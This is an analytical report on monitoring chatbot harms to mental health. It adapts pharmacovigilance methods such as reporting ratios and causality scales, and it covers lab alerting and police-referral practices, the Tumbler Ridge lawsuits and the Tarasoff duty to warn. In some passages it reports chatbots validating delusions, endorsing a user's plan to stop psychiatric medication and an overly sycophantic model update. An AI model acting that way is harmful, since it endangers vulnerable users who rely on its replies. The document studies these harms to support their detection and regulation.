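| | Mention delusions | Do not mention delusions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Other models | 30 | 270 | 300 |

The proportional reporting ratio compares the share of reports that mention delusions:

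**(40 / 200) / (30 / 300) = 20% / 10% = 2.0**

The reporting odds ratio compares the odds, meaning reports with delusions divided by reports without:

**(40 / 160) / (30 / 270) = (40 × 270) / (160 × 30) = 2.25**

If model A had no special connection with delusions, both ratios should be close to 1. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* uses a common set of thresholds for a signal: a proportional reporting ratio of at least 2, at least three cases, a chi-squared statistic (a measure of how far the table departs from chance) of at least 4, and a 95% confidence interval entirely above 1. Model A meets them, with a chi-squared of about 10 and an interval of 1.29 to 3.10, but only narrowly. If one of the 40 reports turned out to be a duplicate, the ratio would fall to 1.96 and model A would no longer qualify as a signal.

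The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) favours applying a threshold to the lower end of the interval, with no separate minimum for the ratio. By that standard, model A would still warrant a closer look after the duplicate was removed. The guideline also recommends limiting false alarms mainly by requiring more reports, because a high minimum ratio could hide a real but modest effect.

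A ratio of 2.0 does not mean that model A doubles anyone's risk of delusions. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* explains that a report database leaves out people who used the product and stayed well. Suppose that 100 million people use model A and 50 million use the others. Model A then has 0.4 reports of delusions per million users and the others have 0.6, so model A has the worse ratio but the lower reporting rate. These rates don't measure risk either, because most harms go unreported and users of one model may be more willing to report than users of another.

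The ratio can also change when the frequency of delusions does not. If 200 more users of model A complained about wrong medical advice, delusions would make up 40 of its 400 reports and the ratio would fall to 1.0. If 20 of the 40 people who reported delusions did so only because of a newspaper story about model A and delusions, the ratio would have been 1.1 without their reports.

The method also assumes that the comparison group covers a wide variety of products, most of them unrelated to the event. That is reasonable for a database that includes antibiotics, blood pressure tablets and vaccines. But a register of chatbots would compare chatbots only with each other, so if they all encouraged delusions equally, every ratio would be close to 1. The method can identify an unusually bad model, but it can't show that chatbots as a whole are safe.

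### Weighing a single case

Reviewers also judge cases one by one. The World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre developed the WHO-UMC system, which has six categories. The table simplifies the criteria that Manjhi and colleagues list.

| Category | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing, no other explanation, improvement on stopping, and return on resuming if the case requires that test |
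| Probable | Reasonable timing, other causes unlikely, improvement on stopping |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but illness or another drug could also explain it |
| Unlikely | Timing makes a link improbable, and other explanations are plausible |
| Conditional | Reviewers need more data or are still examining it |
| Unassessable | The information is too thin or contradictory, and nobody can add to it |

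The other widely used method, the Naranjo scale, uses ten scored questions instead of an overall judgement. An answer of "do not know" always scores zero. A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful".

Suppose the lab finds Dana's conversations and she agrees to share them with her psychiatrist. The conversations show that the chatbot's reply about her tablets came on 3 March, and her sister's count of the remaining tablets suggests that she stopped taking them that morning. She entered hospital on 14 March. She had no phone there, went back on her medication and recovered within three weeks. She has not used a chatbot since.

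| Question | Yes | No | Dana's case | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusive earlier reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | No | 0 |
| Did the event follow use? | +2 | −1 | Yes, 11 days after the reply | +2 |
| Did it improve on stopping? | +1 | 0 | Yes | +1 |
| Did it return on resuming? | +2 | −1 | Not known | 0 |
| Could other causes alone explain it? | −1 | +2 | Yes, bipolar disorder and lost sleep | −1 |
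| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | Not applicable | 0 |
| Toxic level in the blood? | +1 | 0 | Not applicable | 0 |
| Worse at a higher dose? | +1 | 0 | Unclear | 0 |
| Similar reaction to a similar product before? | +1 | 0 | Not known | 0 |
| Objective evidence of the event? | +1 | 0 | Yes, hospital records | +1 |

Dana's case scores 3, or "possible", and is also "possible" under the WHO-UMC system because her illness could explain the admission. A stricter reviewer might say that the event was the mania rather than the admission, and that it began with the sleepless nights before 3 March. The reviewer might also withhold the point for improvement, because Dana restarted her tablets when she lost her phone. The score would then be −1, or "doubtful".

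On both scales, another possible cause counts as evidence against the product's involvement, which works badly here. If Dana relapsed because she stopped her tablets, that would count against the chatbot's involvement, even though its reply may be the reason she stopped. A review of a chatbot case should therefore include questions that neither scale covers, such as whether the idea of stopping came from Dana or the chatbot, whether the reply endorsed it, and whether she mentioned the reply to anyone. Reviewers may find some of the answers in the conversation, whereas a tablet leaves no comparable record of how it affected the patient's decisions.

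The Naranjo scale is poorly suited to suicides. A person who has died cannot stop or resume use, and the questions about placebos and blood levels do not apply. If something else, such as long-standing depression, could have caused the death on its own, the case can score at most 4 until conclusive reports of earlier cases are published. A score of 4 means "possible", so the scale cannot give a stronger rating even when the conversation strongly implicates the chatbot.

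Trained reviewers often disagree even about whether a drug caused a harm. In *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, Mouton, Mehta and colleagues (2017) had four experienced raters assess 48 suspected reactions from South African hospitals. For each case, two raters used the WHO-UMC system and the other two used the Liverpool tool, a flowchart adapted from the Naranjo scale. The WHO-UMC pairs agreed on 34 cases (kappa 0.61) and the Liverpool pairs on 22 (kappa 0.27). Whichever method they used, one rater tended to choose "probable", another "possible" and a third "unlikely". The raters were also unsure how to follow the flowchart when the patient had died.

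*Imputation of adverse drug reactions*, a hospital study, found even lower agreement, with kappas of 0.36 for the WHO-UMC system and 0.20 for the Naranjo scale. A lab that judges its own cases should include outside reviewers, since it has an obvious interest in concluding that its chatbot was unlikely to have contributed to the harm.

Doctors often conclude that the chatbot was one cause among several. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose doctors thought the chatbot had interacted with other factors to influence the patient's behaviour, engagement with treatment and decline, but did not consider it the primary cause. This kind of finding seems more useful than a single score, although it is harder to count.

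### People who were already becoming ill

The hardest problem in judging cause is that people who are becoming ill may turn to chatbots more. Someone who can't sleep at four in the morning has few people to talk to. Mania makes people talkative, and depression can make them avoid their friends. Epidemiologists call the equivalent problem with drugs protopathic bias. A person may take painkillers for stomach pain from an undiscovered tumour, and the painkillers may later appear to have caused the cancer.

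The effect can be large. In a hypothetical group of 100,000 users, 1,000 are about to fall ill for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. Of these, 30% become heavy users, compared with 10% of everyone else. There are then 10,200 heavy users, of whom 300, or 2.9%, fall ill. Among the 89,800 light users, 700, or 0.8%, fall ill. Heavy users fall ill at nearly four times the rate of light users, although the chatbot has harmed nobody.

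*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift into delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. It lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people among the less obvious harms, and says these may come before a marked decline. A psychiatrist could read the same list as early symptoms of an illness that would have developed without the chatbot. Both readings may be right for one person, if lost sleep leads to more chatting, which leads to less sleep.

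Message times can help show whether a user began sleeping less before or after their chatbot use increased, but an illness can begin weeks before it leaves any trace in a log. An A/B test provides stronger evidence. Because the lab assigns users to versions at random, people who are becoming ill should be spread evenly between the two groups. If more users of one version show signs of mania over the following weeks, the difference between the versions is the likely reason. The test would not show whether using either version is worse than using no chatbot.

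### The Danish psychiatric records

Olsen and colleagues, the Danish team that found 38 cases in psychiatric notes, used patient records rather than relying on journalists or volunteers. They included everyone who had at least one contact with the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between 1 September 2022 and 12 June 2025, which gave them 53,974 patients and 10.7 million clinical notes. They searched the notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings that ChatGPT suggested when they asked.

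The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes separately and settled disagreements by discussion. For 38 patients, the notes were compatible with harm to mental health. Delusions were the most common problem (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). Every other category, including mania, had fewer than five patients, and the team withheld the exact numbers to protect their identities. The notes also described 32 patients who had used chatbots in seemingly constructive ways, such as for company or to understand their symptoms, and 20 who had used them for practical tasks.

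Some accounts of the study have dropped the caution in the phrase "compatible with harm." OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an automated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, states that chatbot use "has directly led to" worsening mental health and even suicides. Olsen and colleagues wrote that the notes are by no means evidence of cause, because nobody knows what would have happened to the patients without a chatbot. The OECD's definition of an incident requires a causal link, so classing the study as an incident meant claiming that link.

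Dividing 38 by 53,974 gives 0.07%, but this is not a rate of harm. Staff did not ask patients about chatbots systematically, and the search would have missed a note that mentioned only Replika or "the AI", which lowers the count. The criteria may also inflate it, because they covered delusions about chatbots as well as delusions that chatbots had encouraged. Psychotic patients have long had delusions about radio and television, and some would presumably now have delusions about ChatGPT even if it had not made them worse. Comparing the 38 with the 32 can't establish whether harm is more common than benefit either, because a psychiatrist is more likely to write down a use that seems worrying.

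Notes mentioning chatbots became more common over time. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, attributes part of the rise to greater awareness among staff. He still calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg" and advises caution for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. He bases his argument on both the counts and chatbots' tendency to validate delusions.

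In a stronger study, clinicians would ask every patient the same questions. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* lists topics for clinicians to cover, including why patients use AI, how attached they are to it and how it affects their daily lives. If a clinic covered these at every first appointment, researchers would know who had used a chatbot. They could then follow users and non-users with similar diagnoses and compare their relapses, though they would still have to deal with protopathic bias.

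### Where chatbots differ from medicines

| | Medicines | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Patient or doctor recalls what was taken | Lab's servers record each message and its time |
| Denominator | Company estimates users from sales or prescriptions | Lab can count active accounts |
| Outcome | Doctors often see it | Lab seldom learns of it |
| Product | Fixed formula, with a lot number | Lab can change the model overnight |
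| Dose | Milligrams per day | No agreed unit |
| Intermediary | Usually a doctor or pharmacist | None |
| Known harms | Listed on the label | No standard list |
| Collection of reports | National regulators | No authority with an equivalent system |

AI labs have usage data for each version of a chatbot, so they can calculate reports per million users and avoid many of the weaknesses of disproportionality analysis. But an account does not always correspond to one person, and the lab may no longer have the reported conversation.

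Chatbot use has no established unit of dose. Hours and messages are easy to count, but they don't reflect what the chatbot said: 200 messages about recipes are probably harmless, and one reply about medication may not be. Message counts also rise when mania makes a user talkative, so a high count may be a symptom of the illness rather than a cause (protopathic bias). A better unit might be the number of replies that endorsed a false belief or a dangerous plan, which a classifier could estimate.

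Frequent model changes make the test of stopping and resuming unreliable. If Dana returned to the chatbot in June and stayed well, the reason might be that the lab had replaced the model in April. Unlike a drug company, however, a lab that keeps old versions can rerun the original exchange. It can send Dana's conversation to the March model 1,000 times and count how often the model replies that stopping sounds reasonable. A count of 400 would mean the reply was a regular fault, while a count of two would mean it was rare. The experiment puts no patient at risk, but it measures only the model's behaviour, not its effect on Dana.

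A doctor who prescribes a drug checks the patient's history, warns about side effects and arranges a follow-up. Somebody with bipolar disorder can start using a chatbot without any of this. The doctor is also the person most likely to connect a new symptom with a new drug and report it. Even medicines sold without a prescription come with a leaflet listing known harms.

### Proposals for a similar system

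Several proposals would bring parts of this system to chatbots. *Digital Adverse Events* defines "digital adverse events", the counterpart of drug regulators' adverse events, as unintended negative outcomes that follow interaction with a digital system, whether or not the system caused them. Reviewers would classify each event by the type of problem, the presumed mechanism, the severity, the user's vulnerability and the features of the system. The paper proposes the name "digital psychopathovigilance" for the whole activity.

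Reiter wants governments to require companies to report safety problems and to make reporting easy for users, perhaps by extending existing product-safety systems. He writes that usage data and feedback currently go only to the companies, which treat them as commercially sensitive. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) goes further and calls for safety and efficacy tests before a chatbot's release and full reporting of adverse consequences.

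The drug rules would swamp labs and regulators with reports if they were applied literally to chatbots. On a drug company's own platform, the reporting deadline starts on the day somebody posts enough information, even if no employee has read it. A user who types "I'm 34 and your advice put me in hospital" has arguably supplied all four elements of a valid case, so the lab would have to find that sentence among billions of others within 15 days. Chatbots also have no standard label, so every serious event would count as unexpected and therefore urgent. A workable scheme would need a short list of reportable events, such as suicide attempts and psychiatric admissions, and a public list of known harms for each product.

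Public data can also cause needless alarm. *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024) describes a boom in published analyses of side-effect reports since regulators opened their databases. It cites an estimate that over 66% of these papers over-interpreted their results, for example by claiming a cause or calculating a risk from reports alone. Over 75% left out details that other researchers would need to repeat the work. Chatbots attract far more public interest than most drugs, so careless analysis would spread quickly. This is a good reason to publish denominators, such as the total number of users, and warnings along with the reports. Keeping the reports secret is harder to justify, because newspapers already publish selected cases in their absence.

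Fear of lawsuits is another obstacle. Reiter notes that some health providers may be reluctant to share data because of legal and reputational risk, and labs that are already defending lawsuits have stronger reasons to hesitate. The US drug rule partly addresses this fear. Under the rule, a report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused the harm, and the company may deny that it is one. Companies also replace patients' names with codes. A chatbot law could copy both provisions. The requirement to keep records of adverse events for ten years would be harder to copy, because users may want to delete their conversations much sooner.

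Enforcement for chatbots would need a different basis than it has for drugs. The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval, and so end its sale, if the company fails to keep records or make reports. General-purpose chatbots are released without such an approval, so a regulator would have nothing to withdraw. Drug regulators can also weigh harms against a benefit that the company has demonstrated for a particular illness. A general-purpose chatbot has many uses, such as helping with tax forms or easing loneliness, so a regulator would have no single benefit to weigh against its harms.

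The drug timetable would also be too slow for some failures. Under a 15-day rule, a report from the first day of OpenAI's sycophantic update in April 2025 would have been due more than a week after OpenAI withdrew it. To catch such a fault in time, a lab would have to count reports daily for each version and tell the regulator as soon as the numbers rose.

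## Deciding whom to tell when a user is in danger

Counting reports can lead a lab to withdraw a faulty model, but it doesn't help a user in immediate danger. Once a reviewer has read a flagged conversation and believes the danger is real, the lab has to decide whom else to tell. OpenAI has described its choices in some detail.

| Who hears | Trigger | What they learn | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
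| The user | Signs of distress in the conversation | Local crisis lines, and advice to contact a professional, a friend or emergency services | ChatGPT itself |
| A parent with a linked account | Signs that a teenager is in acute distress, or a ban for conversations about violence | The type of concern, any action on the account, and sources of help | A small team of trained reviewers |
| A contact whom an adult user has named | Talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern | That self-harm came up, with a link to guidance | A small team of trained reviewers |
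| Emergency services | An imminent threat to a teenager's life when OpenAI cannot reach a parent | Only what responders need | OpenAI was still working this out in September 2025 |
| Police | An imminent and credible risk to other people | In one Brazilian case, the user's details and messages | OpenAI, with advice from mental health experts in difficult cases |

OpenAI's stated practices don't provide for alerting anyone when an adult is a danger only to herself and has named no contact. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. In its April 2026 account, it still mentions police only in connection with harm to others. Such a user sees the number of a crisis line and has to call it herself.

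### Parents and trusted contacts

OpenAI launched its parental alerts in late September 2025, about a month after Adam Raine's parents sued the company. As OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) explains, a parent and a teenager must first link their accounts. If software detects signs that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm, reviewers look at the case. If they see acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone alert, unless the parent has opted out. The company later extended the alerts to cover teenagers it bans over violence, according to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*.

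If the alerts had existed and Raine had linked his account, they might well have reached his parents. But a teenager can refuse the link or undo it later, although the parent gets a notice if it is undone. Each teenager can link with only one parent, and the alerts stop when OpenAI identifies the user as 18 or older.

OpenAI admits that it will sometimes raise a false alarm, and thinks this is better than staying silent. For most families that seems right, because a mistaken alert leads only to an awkward conversation. It is less clearly right for a teenager who is in distress because a parent hits him, since a reviewer who knows only that he is suicidal might alert that parent.

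OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature for adults that launched in May. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept. If the software detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify her contact and suggests ways she could start a conversation with that person herself. Reviewers then decide whether to send the contact a short message. The message gives the general reason and asks the contact to check in with the user, but includes no part of the chat.

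The user agreed in advance and chose who would be told, which answers much of the privacy objection. She can also remove the contact at any time, presumably even while the case is under review.

This only works if the user sets it up before she needs it. Sophie Rottenberg hid her suicidal thoughts from her parents, her therapist and her best friend, so she seems unlikely to have named one of them once those thoughts had begun. Dana, the invented user with bipolar disorder, never mentions self-harm, so her sister wouldn't be alerted even if Dana had named her. People with bipolar disorder sometimes agree with relatives on early signs of a relapse, and a lab could let users do the same. For example, Dana could ask ChatGPT, while she was well, to tell her sister if Dana started writing to it at four in the morning several nights in a row.

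There is little evidence on how well either feature works. At launch, parents could expect an alert within hours of a flag. For trusted contacts, OpenAI aims to finish its review in under an hour, but it does not appear to have published how often it meets that target, how many alerts it sends or how many turn out to be mistaken. There also seem to be no figures on what happened to the users afterwards. OpenAI could collect some of this data with little effort by asking each parent or contact, a week after the alert, whether it was warranted.

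In 2025 Character.AI began emailing parents a weekly summary of how long their teenager had spent on the platform and with which characters. The summary may show a parent that something has changed, but it is no use in an emergency. Anthropic added a banner to Claude that offers crisis support when a classifier detects a risk of suicide.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people and then died by suicide. The victims were the attacker's mother and 11-year-old brother, at home, and five students and an educator at the local secondary school. OpenAI had flagged and banned the attacker's ChatGPT account for violent content in June 2025 without telling the police. The attacker later used a second account.

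Those facts are well established, but what happened inside OpenAI in June is less certain. The Wall Street Journal reported that some safety staff wanted to alert the police and that the company decided against it, according to Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*. That account is compatible with an honest disagreement over a borderline case. The province of British Columbia goes further in its lawsuit, alleging that reviewers identified a credible risk and recommended telling the police, and that OpenAI's leadership overruled them. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's systems ever flagged the second account. The company declined to answer when Mark Follman, a journalist at Mother Jones, asked.

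OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised, and the company has revised its criteria for referring users to the police. The April 2026 version still requires an imminent and credible risk to others, but it recognises that users may be dangerous even if they never state a target, a means and a time. OpenAI says it would refer the June account if it discovered the account today.

That is a significant concession about the old policy, but it does not settle whether the law required a call. (US federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later safety improvement to prove earlier negligence.) It is also easy to write criteria after an attack that would have caught the attacker. OpenAI could test the new criteria better by applying them to all the accounts it banned for violence in 2025. The June decision looks like a bad mistake if they pick out 40 accounts, but if they pick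 out 40,000, police would have had great difficulty finding the attacker's.

British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman in a Californian federal court on 21 September 2026. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) quotes the province's claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (the RCMP is Canada's national police force). That is possible, but the call would have come about eight months before the attack. Whether it would have prevented the attack depends on what officers could lawfully have done in the summer of 2025, and whether their actions would still have had an effect in February 2026.

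Security writer P.K. Sharma, who read British Columbia's 39-page complaint against OpenAI, counts it as the 38th Tumbler Ridge case in the court where it was filed (*B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). Families filed seven in April, and another 30 followed on 2 September. The province's premier blamed OpenAI for the September lawsuits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province wants OpenAI to pay its public costs, including policing, health care and a replacement school, but has not named a sum.

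OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suits. In September it wanted any argument over the merits to take place in British Columbia. By November it was also arguing that conversations with AI deserve the same free-speech protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). The free-speech argument applies mostly to the claims about what ChatGPT wrote, and less easily to the claim that OpenAI should have alerted someone.

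Outsiders can't judge the June decision without the records, and OpenAI has resisted releasing them. The province's attorney general said the company refused to share the chat history with her government (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). OpenAI is also challenging an order from the provincial privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). Global News reports that the company has since lost a bid to keep the logs secret.

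### Does a lab have a duty to warn?

When OpenAI launched its parental alerts, Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) noted that the reporting rules for human therapists did not apply to ChatGPT. The province's first claim would narrow this difference between therapists and ChatGPT. The claim rests on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court ruling.

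In 1969, a patient told a psychologist at a university hospital in Berkeley that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They did so briefly and let him go, nobody warned Tarasoff, and about two months later he killed her. The court ruled that therapists in this position must use reasonable care to protect the person in danger, which may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. Its reasoning runs roughly as follows:

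1. People generally have no duty to protect others from a third person, but a special relationship with the dangerous person can create one.
2. A therapist has such a relationship with a patient.
3. The therapist knows, or by the standards of the profession should know, that the patient poses a serious danger of violence.
4. Somebody foreseeable is in danger, and reasonable steps could protect them.
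5. That person's safety outweighs the patient's interest in confidentiality.

The second premise is the hardest to apply to a lab. A therapist takes on a patient and meets him regularly, whereas OpenAI knows most of ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users by little more than an email address. In 1988 the same court refused to hold that pastors who had counselled a suicidal man had a duty to refer him to a professional, partly because they were not therapists. In 2018 it ruled that universities must take reasonable care to protect students from foreseeable violence in class, so the duty can extend to defendants who aren't clinicians. But those universities had a relationship with the people in danger, and OpenAI had none with the children in Tumbler Ridge.

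The province has a better argument if the duty begins only when a human reviews the account. A lab that has only stored a conversation knows almost nothing about the user. Once trained staff have read the conversation in context, judged it dangerous and closed the account, they may know about as much as a therapist does after a worrying session. Those cases would involve a tiny fraction of the billion users, so the lab couldn't argue that it has too many to look after.

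A duty that covers only what labs actually know would give them a reason to review less. A court could prevent this by also holding labs responsible for what they should have known, but then a cautious lab would have to monitor every user.

Therapists are poor at predicting violence. The Tarasoff court accepted this and required only the judgement that a reasonable member of the profession would show. Reviewers at a lab have no comparable profession to set that standard, and they cannot question the user or see their face.

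The reviewers' task is even harder because so few users are dangerous. Suppose that 1,000 of a billion users are planning violence, and that a classifier catches 800 of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the rest, or about 100,000 people. Even if very good reviewers pass on 90% of the real cases and only 1% of the false ones, the police hear about 720 dangerous people and 1,000 harmless ones, so 58% of the referrals are mistaken. These figures are invented, and OpenAI's real filter is probably much stricter, since the company reported "over 200" referrals for the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). A stricter filter refers fewer harmless people, but it also misses more people like the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

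The fourth premise is a problem when the user threatens nobody in particular. California's Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that a county had no duty to warn a neighbourhood about a young offender who had threatened to kill an unspecified child there. The province partly avoids this problem by complaining that OpenAI failed to warn the police, who can investigate without a victim's name. But warning the police may not be enough, since Tarasoff was killed even though her killer's psychologist had called them.

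Confidentiality is in one respect a weaker objection to disclosure for a lab than for a therapist. OpenAI, for example, has no professional duty of secrecy, and it says publicly that it may report threats. But a lab's disclosure policy may affect what hundreds of millions of people are willing to type, while a therapist who breaks a confidence mainly affects one patient's trust.

On balance, Tarasoff supports a narrow duty when a lab's own reviewers have concluded that a user poses a serious danger to others. It gives much less support to a duty to find such users. When the province filed its suit, no court had applied the ruling to an AI company.

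Even a complete victory for the province might not help users who are a danger to themselves. In 1978, a California appeals court declined to extend Tarasoff to a psychiatrist whose patient had died by suicide, because it interpreted the duty to disclose as covering only violence against others. Families such as the Raines therefore have to rely on other arguments.

The province also argues that OpenAI voluntarily took on a duty by telling the public that it detects and refers threats, and then did so carelessly. This argument wouldn't require a special relationship with the attacker, but P.K. Sharma points out that it leaves open whether the authorities or the public relied on OpenAI's statements. If it succeeds, other labs' lawyers will probably advise them to promise less.

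### When a referral may be mistaken

On 19 June 2026, police in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo arrested a 36-year-old farmer because of what he had written to ChatGPT over almost two months. They believed he planned to kill his eight-year-old son before 20 June. OpenAI had reported him to the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities, and the justice ministry passed the case to the police three days before the arrest. If the police were right about the plan, the referral may have saved the boy's life.

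The father denies that he meant to harm his son, and his lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot. The head of the state's cybercrime unit says that what officers found at the father's home corroborated everything OpenAI had sent. BBC News Mundo's *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (2026) reports that he spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August because the investigation had fallen behind. He faces no charges, but he has to wear an electronic tag and may not contact the boy or the boy's mother. Brazilian law normally treats a crime as committed only once someone starts to carry it out, and investigators are still examining his phone for evidence that he had started.

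OpenAI gave the police the Brazilian man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. Rijo, citing a Kyrgyz news site, says the defence lawyer complained about this. InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026) carries the BBC's fuller report in Ukrainian. In that report, the police confirm that the replies were missing, but the objection comes from a different criminal lawyer, Maíra Fernandes. She wants the whole exchange because it could show whether ChatGPT was reacting to the man or steering him. OpenAI would not tell the BBC why it had left the replies out.

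The complaint is a good one, whoever made it first. Without the chatbot's replies, "I would need a gun for that" could be a plan, or an answer to a question about how a character in a story would get into a bank. A lab also has an obvious interest in withholding replies that might embarrass it. There may be reasons to send only a few lines in the first urgent hours, but it is hard to think of a good reason why the police still didn't have the rest after the man had spent seven weeks in custody.

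Some referrals are much easier to defend because the police have a named victim and conduct outside the chat that they can check. In a Florida case, OpenAI reported a man who had described plans to shoot his former girlfriend. According to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*, he had told ChatGPT that he had bought three guns, had sent her photographs of them, and kept calling and texting her. He pleaded guilty to charges that included aggravated stalking and avoided prison.

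A case in Strasbourg is harder to classify. Particle News reports that an elite French police unit arrested a 37-year-old man in April 2026, after the FBI passed on questions he had asked ChatGPT about getting a gun to kill an intelligence agent. Officers found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case because he had done nothing beyond asking. He had a history of psychiatric problems, and he went from custody into hospital against his will. He may have badly needed treatment, but an armed raid is a frightening and dangerous way to get it. (The report doesn't establish that OpenAI made the referral.)

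Teenagers also say violent things they don't mean. In September 2025, police in Florida arrested a 13-year-old who had asked ChatGPT about killing a friend. He said he was joking. Geekflare's *Florida Teen Arrested After Asking ChatGPT About Killing His Friend* reports that the warning came from his school's monitoring software, not from OpenAI. A lab that reads far more teenagers' messages than any school will find many more such jokes.

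Publicity about arrests may also stop people from confiding in a chatbot. A new mother with obsessive-compulsive disorder may have intrusive thoughts of hurting her baby, which horrify her and which she is very unlikely to act on. If she has read about the Brazilian farmer, she may decide to tell nobody. The size of this effect is uncertain, but labs could estimate it by checking whether users disclose such thoughts less often in the weeks after a widely reported arrest.

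Patricia Peck, a Brazilian specialist in digital law, told the BBC that a duty to act arises when there is a particular victim, the means to carry out the threat and an immediate risk. OpenAI was previously criticized for waiting too long, and its revised criteria are less strict than Peck's. Her test would have covered the Florida stalker and perhaps the farmer. It is unclear from public information whether it would have covered the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025.

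When a threat is vague, a lab's staff could contact a parent, a trusted contact or, where one exists, a mental health crisis team. If they find an identifiable victim or signs of preparation, they could go to the police and send the full exchange, including the model's replies. If a manager refuses a referral that reviewers recommended, the manager should have to write down why, and someone else should review the account again a few weeks later, which OpenAI had time to do several times between June and February.

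## Giving outside researchers access to the evidence

Only OpenAI can check how well it chooses which users to refer to the police, because it holds the records. Researchers who want to know whether chatbots make people ill have the same problem. They have six main routes to evidence, which give them different amounts of control.

| Route | Who sets the question | Who controls the data | Who decides on publication |
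|---|---|---|---|
| Joint study with a lab | Both | Mostly the lab | Both, under their agreement |
| Grant from a lab | Researchers, but the lab picks the winners | Researchers, who usually collect their own | Usually the researchers |
| Donated chat logs | Researchers | Users, then researchers | Researchers |
| Secure data room | Researchers, subject to approval | The lab or a trusted third party | Researchers, after a privacy check |
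| Access ordered by law | Researchers, within the law's purposes | The lab, which has to open it | Researchers, within legal limits |
| Testing from outside | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers, though a lab's terms may restrict timing |

These arrangements are typical, but a contract can change any of them. A lab that lets researchers publish freely but chooses which conversations they see still has a lot of influence over the results.

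### OpenAI's studies with MIT

The main example of joint research is a pair of 2025 studies on "affective use", meaning emotional engagement with ChatGPT. OpenAI analysed conversations on its platform, and a team at the MIT Media Lab ran a randomised trial (OpenAI and MIT Media Lab, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*). *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the platform study.

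For that study, OpenAI wrote 25 classifiers. Each was a prompt that asked a language model a question, such as whether the chatbot had called the user by a pet name. Five broad classifiers looked for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence, and the narrower ones ran only if a related broad one had found something. Nobody read the conversations, and the study kept only the labels. OpenAI made about 36 million classifications on more than three million conversations. (The joint summary mentions nearly 40 million "interactions", which seems to mean classifications.)

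OpenAI compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. It also received 4,076 survey replies. Among about 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English, most rarely or never triggered a typical classifier. The top tenth triggered the classifiers regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. Some users became more emotional over three months, but Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the model or an event in the user's life was the cause.

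The trial recruited 2,539 adults, of whom 981 finished. They used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The trial randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, practical topics or anything they liked. This made nine groups of about 109 people. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

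On average, participants ended the month less lonely but socialised less. The heaviest users socialised less than others and showed more dependence and problematic use. For the same amount of use, people with either voice did better than people with text on everything except socialising, but long use of the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use. The MIT team revised its report in October 2025, so these earlier comparisons between voice and text are provisional.

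The trial shows only a correlation between heavy use and worse outcomes, because participants chose how long to chat. For socialising, the correlation was −0.217, so time spent accounts for about 5% of the variation in how people changed (the square of the correlation). People who socialised less at the start also tended to use ChatGPT slightly more, so some of the difference may have predated their use of the chatbot. Because every participant used a chatbot, the fall in average loneliness could reflect the time of year.

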